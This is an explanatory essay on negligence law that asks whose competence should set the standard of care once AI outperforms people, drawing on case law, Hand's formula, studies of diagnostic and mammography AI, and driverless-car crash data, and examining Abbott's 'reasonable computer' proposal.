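# Whose competence defines reasonable care once AI outperforms people at a task

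## How negligence law measures care

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone else. It is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and accident victims who sue for compensation usually rely on it. Reasonable care is the care that courts require of anyone whose conduct could injure others. To decide whether a driver who ran a red light or a doctor who misread a scan took reasonable care, a court asks what a competent driver or doctor would have done.

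Until recently, only humans drove cars or diagnosed illness, so the competent person in this comparison had to be human. AI systems now do both, and some outperform specialists. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites such results for reading mammograms and detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. When a machine does a task better than competent people, whose competence should a court use to measure care? Most of the rules judges would apply to that question are much older than computers.

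### Duty, breach, causation, harm

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates for the harm they suffered. Duty is seldom disputed in driving or medicine, since drivers owe a duty to other people on the road and doctors owe one to their patients. Causation is often disputed, above all in medicine, where the patient was usually already ill and the hospital holds most of the information. But a court has to decide what the defendant should have done before it can ask whether doing it would have prevented the injury. A machine that outperforms people makes a difference to that first decision, which is the question of breach.

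Berz notes that lawyers use "standard of care" to mean two things. The first is the person, group or system whose performance a court uses to judge the defendant's, such as the reasonable person or the competent surgeon. "Comparator" is a clearer name for this benchmark. The second is the conduct that the comparator implies at a given time, such as wearing gloves, ordering a scan or braking for a school bus.

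The conduct that negligence law requires changes with professional knowledge, while the comparator stays the same. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital became paralyzed after disinfectant seeped through invisible cracks into glass ampoules of spinal anesthetic. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal found no negligence, because competent anesthetists in 1947 did not know that this could happen. An anesthetist who stored ampoules the same way a few years later, when textbooks described the danger, would have lost under the same comparison with a competent anesthetist.

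Much of the argument about AI depends on distinguishing the benchmark for care from the actions it requires. If competent radiologists come to check their readings against software, a radiologist who never does so may be negligent, but the benchmark is still a radiologist. If a court instead measures the radiologist by the software's accuracy, the benchmark itself has changed. Berz holds that the benchmark stays the same and only the required actions change with society's legitimate expectations. That is a fair account of the cases so far, but it does not settle whether judges ought to keep the same benchmark.

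### The prudent neighbor

The comparator is objective, meaning courts do not adjust it to the defendant's own abilities. *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, shows what the alternative would have been. Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay ferments and can ignite by itself, and for five weeks people warned him of the danger. He replied that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the rick, but this may have increased the danger. The rick caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then burned down two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

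The trial judge had told the jury to ask what caution a prudent man would have used. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should instead have been asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also complained that nobody could tell what a prudent man would do, because prudence varies with people's faculties. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a rule tied to each person's judgment would be hopelessly vague, "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had long managed to apply the prudent-man rule. The judges treated that rule as already well established and refused a new trial.

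Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave a fuller defense of the objective standard in *The Common Law* (1881). He imagined a man "born hasty and awkward" who keeps having accidents. Heaven may make allowances for him, but his slips do his neighbors as much damage as anyone else's carelessness. Courts therefore ignore his handicap, because they cannot measure a person's powers precisely and because people who live together need to be able to count on a certain average of conduct from one another. Measurement is much less of a problem with a machine, since a tester can run it on thousands of cases and count the errors. But the neighbors still need to be able to count on a certain level of care, because carelessness harms them whether it comes from a person or a machine.

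The best-known modern example is a 1971 decision of the English Court of Appeal, which Malcomson summarizes in *Nettleship v Weston*. Mr. Nettleship agreed to teach a friend, Mrs. Weston, to drive after checking that her insurance was in order. During a lesson, she failed to straighten the wheel after a bend, mounted the curb and hit a lamppost, and he fractured his knee. She argued that he knew she was a beginner and could not expect her to drive like an experienced motorist. The court still held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver, but it halved his damages because he had been partly in control of the car. Lord Denning, one of the three judges, conceded that the learner was not morally at fault. He justified the high standard largely by the fact that Parliament required drivers to insure themselves against injuring others.

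Chief Justice Gleeson questioned that justification in the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), saying that the reasoning probably runs the other way, and that drivers have to carry insurance because they can do so much harm. He had a stronger argument for the result itself. Since 1986 Australian courts had applied a lower standard when a learner injured their supervisor, asking what an inexperienced driver of ordinary prudence would have done. Four lower-court judges had applied that test to the accident in *Imbree* and reached four different results, the sort of trouble Tindal had predicted in 1837. The High Court abandoned the test.

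There are exceptions for children and for some disabilities. Holmes's example was a blind man, whom no court requires to see.

Negligence law does not excuse people for below-average ability, but it does require experts to use their expertise. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), a man who had driven trucks for 31 years had collided with a car at a rainy intersection. An instructor testified that truck drivers learn to cut their speed by a third on wet pavement, which he had not done. The trial judge told the jury to consider what a reasonable driver with a commercial license would have known and done, and the jury put 65 percent of the blame on him. His lawyers objected that this held him to a higher standard than other motorists. The Supreme Court held that the standard was ordinary care for everyone, and that special knowledge or skill was one of the circumstances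 in which he had to exercise it. English courts also hold defendants to any extra knowledge they have.

The difference between a higher standard and the same standard applied to someone who knows more matters for AI. A doctor who has a machine's diagnosis on the screen knows something that a colleague without the machine does not. A court can ask what a reasonable doctor would do with that information, without changing whom the doctor is compared to.

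### Weighing a precaution

Even a prudent person skips many precautions. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care: how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

Judge Learned Hand had put the same factors into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a tug's crew readjusted the lines of some barges in the crowded wartime harbor, and six barges broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller, which holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody knew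 she was leaking. Was her owner careless to leave her without an attendant? Hand called the probability of an accident P, the loss it would cause L, and the burden of the precaution B. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand put no figures into the formula, so these are invented. A hospital is deciding whether to have a second radiologist read every scan, at $20 each. In one scan out of 1,000, the first reader misses a cancer that the second would catch, and the late diagnosis costs the patient $100,000 on average. P × L is then 0.001 × $100,000, or $100 a scan. That is more than $20, so the hospital is negligent if it skips the second reading. But second readers also raise false alarms. If the needless tests and biopsies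 cost $90 a scan, spread over all patients, the burden rises to $110 and the hospital may skip the second reading. If software can do the second reading for $1, with the same accuracy and the same number of false alarms, the burden falls to $91 and the hospital is again negligent without it.

In this example, software changed what the hospital had to do without any court having to compare a doctor with a machine. Hand's inequality has no term for who or what takes the precaution. It also requires numbers that the parties to a lawsuit rarely have, so English lawyers use it to guide judgment, not to do arithmetic. They speak of a "negligence calculus" and add the social value of the defendant's activity to the list of factors. The formula is much more useful for deliberate choices, such as whether to buy a scanner or post a watchman, than for mistakes such as a doctor missing a tumor on a scan.

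### The professional standard

Most judges drive, so they can assess what a careful driver would have done, but they cannot do the same for an anesthetist. For professionals, courts therefore apply the professional standard, which is what competent members of the profession would do. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) gave this standard its usual wording in English law, although *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, traces the idea through more than a century of earlier cases. Mr. Bolam had received electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug or anyone holding him down, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the hospital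 won.

The rule spares judges from deciding medical controversies and lets doctors predict how a court will treat them. But Berz also points out that if custom alone defines care, a doctor who tries something better risks liability when it goes wrong, while one who keeps to the old method does not.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, loosened the rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* in 1997. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital after his breathing failed and his heart stopped, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a body of opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. He added that courts would rarely reject the view of distinguished experts.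 The court did not reject the view against inserting a tube, since the procedure carries risks for a small child, and the family lost.

Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a court was willing to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for a diagnostic test, even though the chance of serious harm was small. American courts can reject custom more directly outside the professions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit faulted tug owners for lacking radio sets that few tugs then carried.

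English courts require a doctor to tell a patient about the risks that a reasonable person would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. The UK Supreme Court set out the limit of that rule in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), where a cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient with chest pains because she did not think them appropriate. The court unanimously held that professional opinion determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and so which ones the doctor has to discuss.

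The professional standard strongly protects a doctor who declines to use a better machine, as long as a responsible body of doctors also declines and can give a logical reason.

### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not anyone was careless. It replaces negligence for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for products that leave the factory faulty. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, gives the textbook example of an exploding soda bottle. The manufacturer is liable, however good its quality control, because the bottle differs from its design. European Union law goes further than American law by making producers liable for defective products generally, without proof of fault.

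A product can also be dangerous because of its design, even when it is built exactly as intended. A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes the maker liable, and claimants often prove one by pointing to a safer feasible design. Many American courts apply a "risk-utility" test, which weighs the costs and benefits of the alternative design much as Hand weighed the cost of an attendant on the barge. Others ask how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. These tests replace ordinary negligence when the claimant sues the maker over a product's design, rather than suing the person who was using it.

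A self-driving car has no driver who could be careless, and Selbst reports a broad consensus among tort scholars that liability for crashes will shift to manufacturers. But most medical AI only advises a doctor, who still decides, so the patient's claim remains one in negligence against the doctor. Selbst thinks it should stay that way, since professionals could otherwise shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". Courts therefore already judge people and products differently, comparing a human driver with a competent driver and a car's design with another design.

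### Three answers

Courts could respond in three ways to a machine that outperforms competent people. One is to raise the standard for people. Courts now use a human comparator, a competent person doing the task without the machine. They could replace it with a machine comparator, meaning another AI system or a set of them doing the same task, or with a mixed comparator made up of everyone who does the task, people and machines together. The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed a version of this, with a "reasonable computer" as the eventual measure for human defendants. *Nettleship* lends it some support, since Mrs. Weston had to meet a standard that she personally could not reach. But other drivers could reach it, and she could have stayed off the road until she did. No amount of practice would let a radiologist match a machine that detects what human eyes cannot, and Selbst argues that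 no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care on their part could not have prevented.

Another answer is to judge a machine against other machines. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian would be at fault if other driverless systems would have stopped, even if most human drivers would have hit the pedestrian too. This standard builds on the law of design defects and can become very demanding as the best systems improve.

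The remaining answer is to judge people by a human standard and machines by a stricter one for the same task. People would then be required to do only what people can do. But this departs from what *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016) describes as the foundation of present law, a standard of care that is uniform across the population and rarely varies with each actor's skills. A pedestrian with a broken leg could recover damages from the company behind a driverless car but get nothing from a human driver who had made the same mistake.

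## What it means for a machine to outperform people

A court has to choose among these three answers only if a machine outperforms competent people, which can mean several things. Software may beat the average doctor but not the best ones. It may do well on puzzling cases from a medical journal and badly on a ward. Many studies test doctors who use the software, not the software alone. Each of these results bears differently on what a court could have expected of a particular doctor or driver.

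### Radiologists with software

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

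Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the group with AI and 73.8 percent in the control group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so the higher detection rate with AI did not come from more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

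The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a fall of 12 percent, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the AI group would do no more than 20 percent worse on this measure.

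These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced later. Some of the extra cancers could probably have waited until the next screening without much harm. But AI raised the detection rate for invasive cancers, not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. These details would matter in a lawsuit, because a patient has to prove that a missed cancer harmed her.

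A hospital that keeps two radiologists on every scan would find it hard to argue that the software is a burden, apart from its price, so B in Hand's formula is small. But a radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it shows what competent radiologists can achieve with a particular tool, which bears on the conduct that reasonable care requires. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it gives a court no figure for the machine's own performance to compare with a radiologist's.

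### Better than which doctors

Studies of software working alone report much larger gaps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model with the full case file gave it only the findings it requested. The system used one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who objected to wasteful tests.

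The system's most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases correctly. A cheaper configuration diagnosed 79.9 percent correctly and spent $2,396 per case on tests and visits. Twenty-one practicing physicians used the same interface to work on the 56 most recent cases. They averaged 19.9 percent correct and spent $2,963 per case, and the best of them got 41 percent correct.

The system was four times as accurate as these doctors, but they were not working as competent doctors normally do. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and generalists are supposed to refer baffling cases to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. They also barred the doctors from using search engines and other online sources, because the published answers are online. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. A doctor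 who settled such a case from memory in that time, without consulting anyone, might well be negligent, so the study's human benchmark is lower than the one a court would use.

The size of the gap between software and clinicians can depend on which clinicians the researchers recruit. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (April 2026) evaluates software that checks scans of unborn babies for a missing corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. The software was right 97 percent of the time. Clinicians with more than three years of experience scored 90.1 percent, and those with more than five years scored 96.8 percent. The software clearly outperformed the first group and roughly matched the second, so a court would have to decide which group represents the competent clinician before it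 could say whether the machine was better.

Competent performance is also different from average performance. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written case descriptions with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. The models' combined answers beat 85 percent of the physicians, and beat or tied with 93 percent. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much weaker than current models.

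Half of any profession performs below its median, and most of those people are not negligent, so a doctor can score well below such a machine and still be competent. Seven percent of the physicians did better than the machine, although many of them had tried only a few cases and some were probably lucky. If one of these physicians were the defendant, the machine's lead over everyone else would prove little, as Berz argues.

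### Doctors and software together

Zöller and colleagues were mainly interested in combining diagnoses from doctors and models. They pooled the lists of possible diagnoses, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. Mixed groups beat groups of only doctors and groups of only models, because doctors and models make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. Adding doctors helped the weakest models most, so the gain may shrink as models improve.

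In that study, no doctor saw the machine's answer before giving their own. Doctors who do see it can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis that Berz also cites, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A doctor who can overrule a better machine may therefore produce worse results than the machine would alone.

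*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them accept or reject it.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures both the benefit and the harm of giving physicians a diagnostic AI's advice. The "correction rate" is the share of wrong first diagnoses that physicians corrected after seeing the AI's suggestion, and the "misleading rate" is the share of correct first diagnoses that they replaced with wrong ones. The AI helped most with extremely rare diseases, where physicians did worst on their own, but physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis.

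The study calculates net benefit by subtracting the misleading rate from the correction rate, which can give the wrong impression. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. Advice with a correction rate of 30 percent fixes 6 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but a misleading rate of 10 percent spoils 8 of the 80 correct ones. The net benefit is 20 percentage points, yet two more patients end up with a wrong diagnosis. The same misleading rate spoils more diagnoses when the doctor is more accurate.

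A mistake that a whole profession shares is hard to call negligent under the professional standard, so it matters whether doctors who all use the same software start making the same mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that AI help made participants' errors less alike. A score for how often participants made the same errors as one another fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI help during diagnosis, but only to 41.3 with help during training alone.

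Doctors have a reason to follow software's output if it outperforms them when working alone, and a reason to use it if they do better with it than without it. Neither finding implies the other. The Swedish trial supports using the software, but it did not test whether a radiologist who disagreed with it should have deferred to it.

### From test cases to patients

None of the 304 cases in the Microsoft study involved a patient who was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. Most people who see a doctor are not seriously ill, which makes a positive result less likely to be correct. Berz describes a mammogram that catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women, when one woman in 100 has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 who have cancer and about 89 of the 990 who do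 not, so a flagged woman has only about a 9 percent chance of having cancer. A system that solves most of the hardest cases could still send many healthy people for biopsies.

Software can also fail on patients who differ from the ones in its training data. Berz cites research showing that machine-learning models of a kind hospitals use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Developers had trained many such models on old health records, and the models did badly when a patient's vital signs were abnormal, which is when a warning is most useful. The Swedish result is much stronger evidence than a high score on journal cases, because the trial followed ordinary women in a screening program and the researchers waited to see who developed cancer.

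### Driverless cars

The evidence on driving comes mostly from public roads, and mostly from one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and about 222 billion miles driven by people.

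The researchers first had to make the crash reports comparable, because federal rules made driverless-car companies report even tiny scrapes, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. They read the companies' reports and kept only the 22 percent of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. By that count, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

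Waymo's own figures are similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the latest peer-reviewed analysis, covers 56.7 million miles and reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types. Through June 2026, over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

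A crash rate, though, counts every crash, whoever caused it, so it doesn't measure carelessness. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in their comparison, and possibly in five more. Liability insurance claims come closer to what a court looks at, since people claim against the driver they blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers overall, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

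Some of the gap in injuries is due to empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, rather than to better driving. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all driverless-car operators to estimate that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Crash counts also leave out some bad driving, such as when driverless cars passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, as Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out.

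The human figure in these comparisons is an average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, and negligence law uses a standard closer to the second. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) compares the company's system with a computer model of that kind of driver, who is sober and always watching the danger. In simulations of fatal crashes, Waymo's system avoided more collisions than the model did.

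None of this applies to other driverless systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A low crash rate also doesn't decide an individual case, such as whether the Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in 2026 should have stopped in time.

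### Better overall, worse for some

A machine that does better than people on average may be no better, or worse, for some groups of people. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on two crashes. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists 19 percent more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than three times as high. Data from more miles have since removed much of this doubt. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65 over the same distance.

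In the Swedish trial, the software also helped women whose scans are difficult to read. Among women with extremely dense breasts, screening caught 71.1 percent of cancers with AI and 60 percent without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

A machine that outperforms people overall can still do worse for some patients, and its overall score may not show this. Suppose that radiologists catch 85 percent of cancers in every group of patients. A machine catches 92 percent among the 900 cancer patients who resemble those in its training data, but only 70 percent among the 100 who do not. The machine finds 898 of the 1,000 cancers and the radiologists find 850, but in the smaller group the machine finds 15 fewer than the radiologists do.

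A hospital that knew about this could keep a radiologist on the scans of those 100 patients. The extra reading costs little and would prevent 15 late diagnoses, so Hand's formula would favor it, and the hospital could not defend itself by pointing to the 898. Berz adds that English doctors may have to disclose a known weakness of this kind to patients in the affected group. If nobody had tested the machine on these patients, the doctor would have nothing definite to disclose. The patients would face the same risk but would find it harder to prove that anyone was careless.

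### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Even for the same patients, a machine and a person can make different kinds of mistakes. Driverless cars differ from human drivers in the kinds of crashes they have, as well as the number. Jang found that driverless cars rarely have single-vehicle crashes or crashes in which one car turns across another's path. In rear-end crashes severe enough to compare, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

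In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, automated cars were stationary 65 percent of the time, against 6 percent for human-driven cars. A stationary car may still be partly to blame if it stopped where no person would have. Abrupt braking could similarly get automated cars hit from behind more often and make their own record in rear-end crashes look better than it is. Jang checked for this and found no sign of it, since automated cars were stationary in 52 percent of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65 percent.

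An invented example from radiology shows why the kind of mistake matters. Two readers look at the same 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. Each reader misses 10 cancers and wrongly flags 50 healthy patients, so they are equally accurate. The first is a radiologist, and the 10 tumors she misses are so faint that most competent colleagues would miss them too. The second is a machine that finds seven of those faint tumors but misses the other three, along with seven large ones that any competent radiologist would notice at a glance.

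If a court compares each mistake with what a competent radiologist would have done, the machine is the careless reader. The first reader has done nothing wrong by that standard, and none of her 10 patients has a good claim, while a radiologist who had made the machine's mistakes would lose seven cases. But this method leaves out the seven patients whose faint tumors the machine found, because they have no injury to sue over and no court will hear about them.

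A patient about to be screened has no reason to prefer the radiologist to the machine, because she does not know whether she has a tumor or what it looks like, and both readers miss one cancer in ten. If the machine missed only eight in a hundred, she ought to choose it, however bizarre its mistakes. Calling it careless because its errors look stupid to people would then lead to some patients' deaths.

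Still, the stupid errors are the ones a person can prevent cheaply. If a radiologist glanced at every scan the machine had cleared, at $2 each, the hospital would pay less than $2,000 and catch all seven large tumors. If a late diagnosis costs a patient $100,000 on average, those glances would prevent $700,000 of harm, so a hospital that let the machine read alone would be negligent under Hand's formula. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that let the radiologist read alone would be negligent if the machine cost $1 a scan, since it would find seven of the tumors she missed. Together they would miss only three cancers, but they might wrongly flag up to 100 healthy patients instead of 50, and the cost of the extra biopsies would count against using both.

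Both hospitals are therefore negligent under Hand's formula if those biopsies are cheap enough. The hospital that relied on the radiologist would probably still meet the professional standard.

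## Whether people should be held to the machine's level

Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes that once software outperforms people at a task, courts should judge people by what the software would have done. Anyone who fell short of that standard would be liable, so careful people would lose cases that they now win. His argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

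### Abbott's argument

He begins by listing several aims of tort law, including fairness and spreading losses, but says lawyers agree that reducing accidents is a central one, and perhaps the main one. Liability reduces accidents by making people pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to avoid it. He also predicts that machines will become safer than people at many tasks, starting with driving.

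Abbott concludes from these two claims that the law should not put safer machines at a disadvantage. A person who causes an accident is liable only if careless, while the maker of a defective product is strictly liable. If a human driver and a driverless system cost a taxi company the same, the company would therefore prefer the human, even if the system were safer. Under Abbott's proposal, once a maker had proved that its system was safer on average than a person, a court would ask whether the system had acted carelessly, as it would ask about a person, and would ignore the quality of the design. The maker would still pay any damages. If the maker had predicted one death every 200 million miles and the cars then killed someone every 50 million, strict liability would return.

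Abbott limits this to machines that take a person's place, and illustrates the limit with cranes. If a crane tips over, its maker is strictly liable. If a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passerby, a court judges the operator in negligence. If an unmanned crane makes the same mistake, present law applies strict liability, but he thinks the law should apply negligence, as it does to the operator.

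He would accept a weaker incentive to improve machines because replacing people saves more lives. Suppose a person and a driverless car each drive 10 billion miles. The person kills someone every 100 million miles and the car every billion, so together they kill 110 people. Making the car another ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second car of the original model would reduce it to 20.

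Abbott argues that if courts may compare a machine with a person, they should also judge people against the machine once it is safer and practical to use. Doing one's best would no longer be a defense. He borrows Holmes's example of a man born hasty and awkward, and says that everyone is hasty and awkward compared to the computer. He keeps this position in *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott, 2020), a chapter of his later book. According to Law Gazette's review of the book, *The Reasonable Robot*, the book's unifying theme is "legal neutrality", the idea that the law should not discriminate between human and artificial intelligence.

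### Whether strict liability holds machines back

The evidence that machines were safer was thin in 2018. Abbott cited one death in about 130 million miles on Tesla's Autopilot, compared with one in about 100 million for human drivers. A second death the next day would have made Autopilot look more dangerous than people. Waymo's record now supports his prediction much better, but only for its own cars. He allows for this by requiring each manufacturer to prove the safety of its own system.

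Abbott's claim that the law puts machines at a disadvantage is weaker. Most of a driverless car's mistakes would count as design defects, which many American courts already judge by a risk-utility test close to negligence. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the common view that robots pose formidable challenges to existing tort law. Abbott wrote in 2018 that strict liability is easier to establish than negligence. But InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law*, based on a later interview, reports his view that a claim against a driverless car's manufacturer could be very difficult and costly to prove. If so, product liability may protect makers more than it burdens them. That would justify simplifying the claims, but it wouldn't show that the law discourages automation.

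Even if makers had to pay for every accident, a much safer machine would still cost less in damages than a person. Call the harm that a human driver causes per mile H, the share of it for which courts find the driver careless S, and the harm that the machine causes per mile M. Strict liability makes the machine more expensive in damages only if

M > S × H

If human drivers kill 100 people in 10 billion miles and courts find them at fault for half of those deaths, they owe damages for 50. A car that is ten times safer kills 10 people over the same distance, and under strict liability its maker owes damages for all 10. Strict liability would favor human drivers only if the car were less than twice as safe. The maker's real advantage is smaller, because many drivers carry too little insurance to pay a large claim in full, while a large company can pay. But Abbott expects the choice between negligence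 and strict liability to stop mattering once machines cause very little harm.

Easing makers' liability would therefore matter mostly for machines only slightly safer than people. The comparison he proposes for human defendants does not depend on easing makers' liability, because a legislature could leave product liability alone and still judge drivers against driverless cars.

### A child in the road

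Abbott gives the example of a car traveling at 40 miles an hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. An automated version of the same car stops in about 100 feet. The human driver hits the child, and Abbott would hold the driver liable because the automated car would have stopped in time. He thinks it would be easier to prove what the automated car would have done than what a reasonable person would have done, since engineers can measure how fast software reacts and how long a car takes to brake.

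The driver might lose that case under present law too. At 40 miles an hour a car covers about 59 feet a second. Suppose it needs 80 feet to brake to a stop. The automated car then travels only 20 feet, or a third of a second, before braking. A human driver has 70 feet, or 1.2 seconds, to react, and an attentive one may well manage that. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the child at about 19 miles an hour. A jury could reasonably decide that a competent driver would have stopped in time.

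Holding the driver to the machine's level makes a difference when the child appears closer to the car. The table rests on the assumption that 40 miles an hour was a reasonable speed for the road.

| Child appears at | Driver must react within | Automated car | Driver liable under a human comparator? | Driver liable under a machine comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 feet | 1.2 seconds | Stops | Only if a competent driver would have stopped | Yes |
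| 110 feet | 0.5 seconds | Stops | No | Yes |
| 90 feet | 0.2 seconds | Hits the child | No | No |

Hardly anyone could react in time to an unexpected danger at 110 feet, but a court using the machine comparator makes the driver pay however careful she is. Abbott says his rule makes people "essentially strictly liable" for their accidents. The rule excuses the driver at 90 feet, where the machine would have hit the child too, but accidents that the machine can't avoid become rarer as machines improve.

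Holding drivers to the machine's standard can reduce accidents only by changing what they do before the child appears. The driver cannot learn to react in a third of a second, but she can drive more slowly. At 29 miles an hour, with the same brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would have stopped in about 106 feet. The threat of liability could push her to drive at that speed or to let a machine drive. On a street full of children, a court that compared her with a reasonable human driver could already fault her for driving at 40.

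A radiologist can't meet a machine's standard by slowing down, because looking at a scan for longer doesn't reveal a tumor too faint for human eyes. To avoid liability under that standard, she would have to use the machine, stop reading scans, or send many more healthy patients for further tests.

### A tenth of a second

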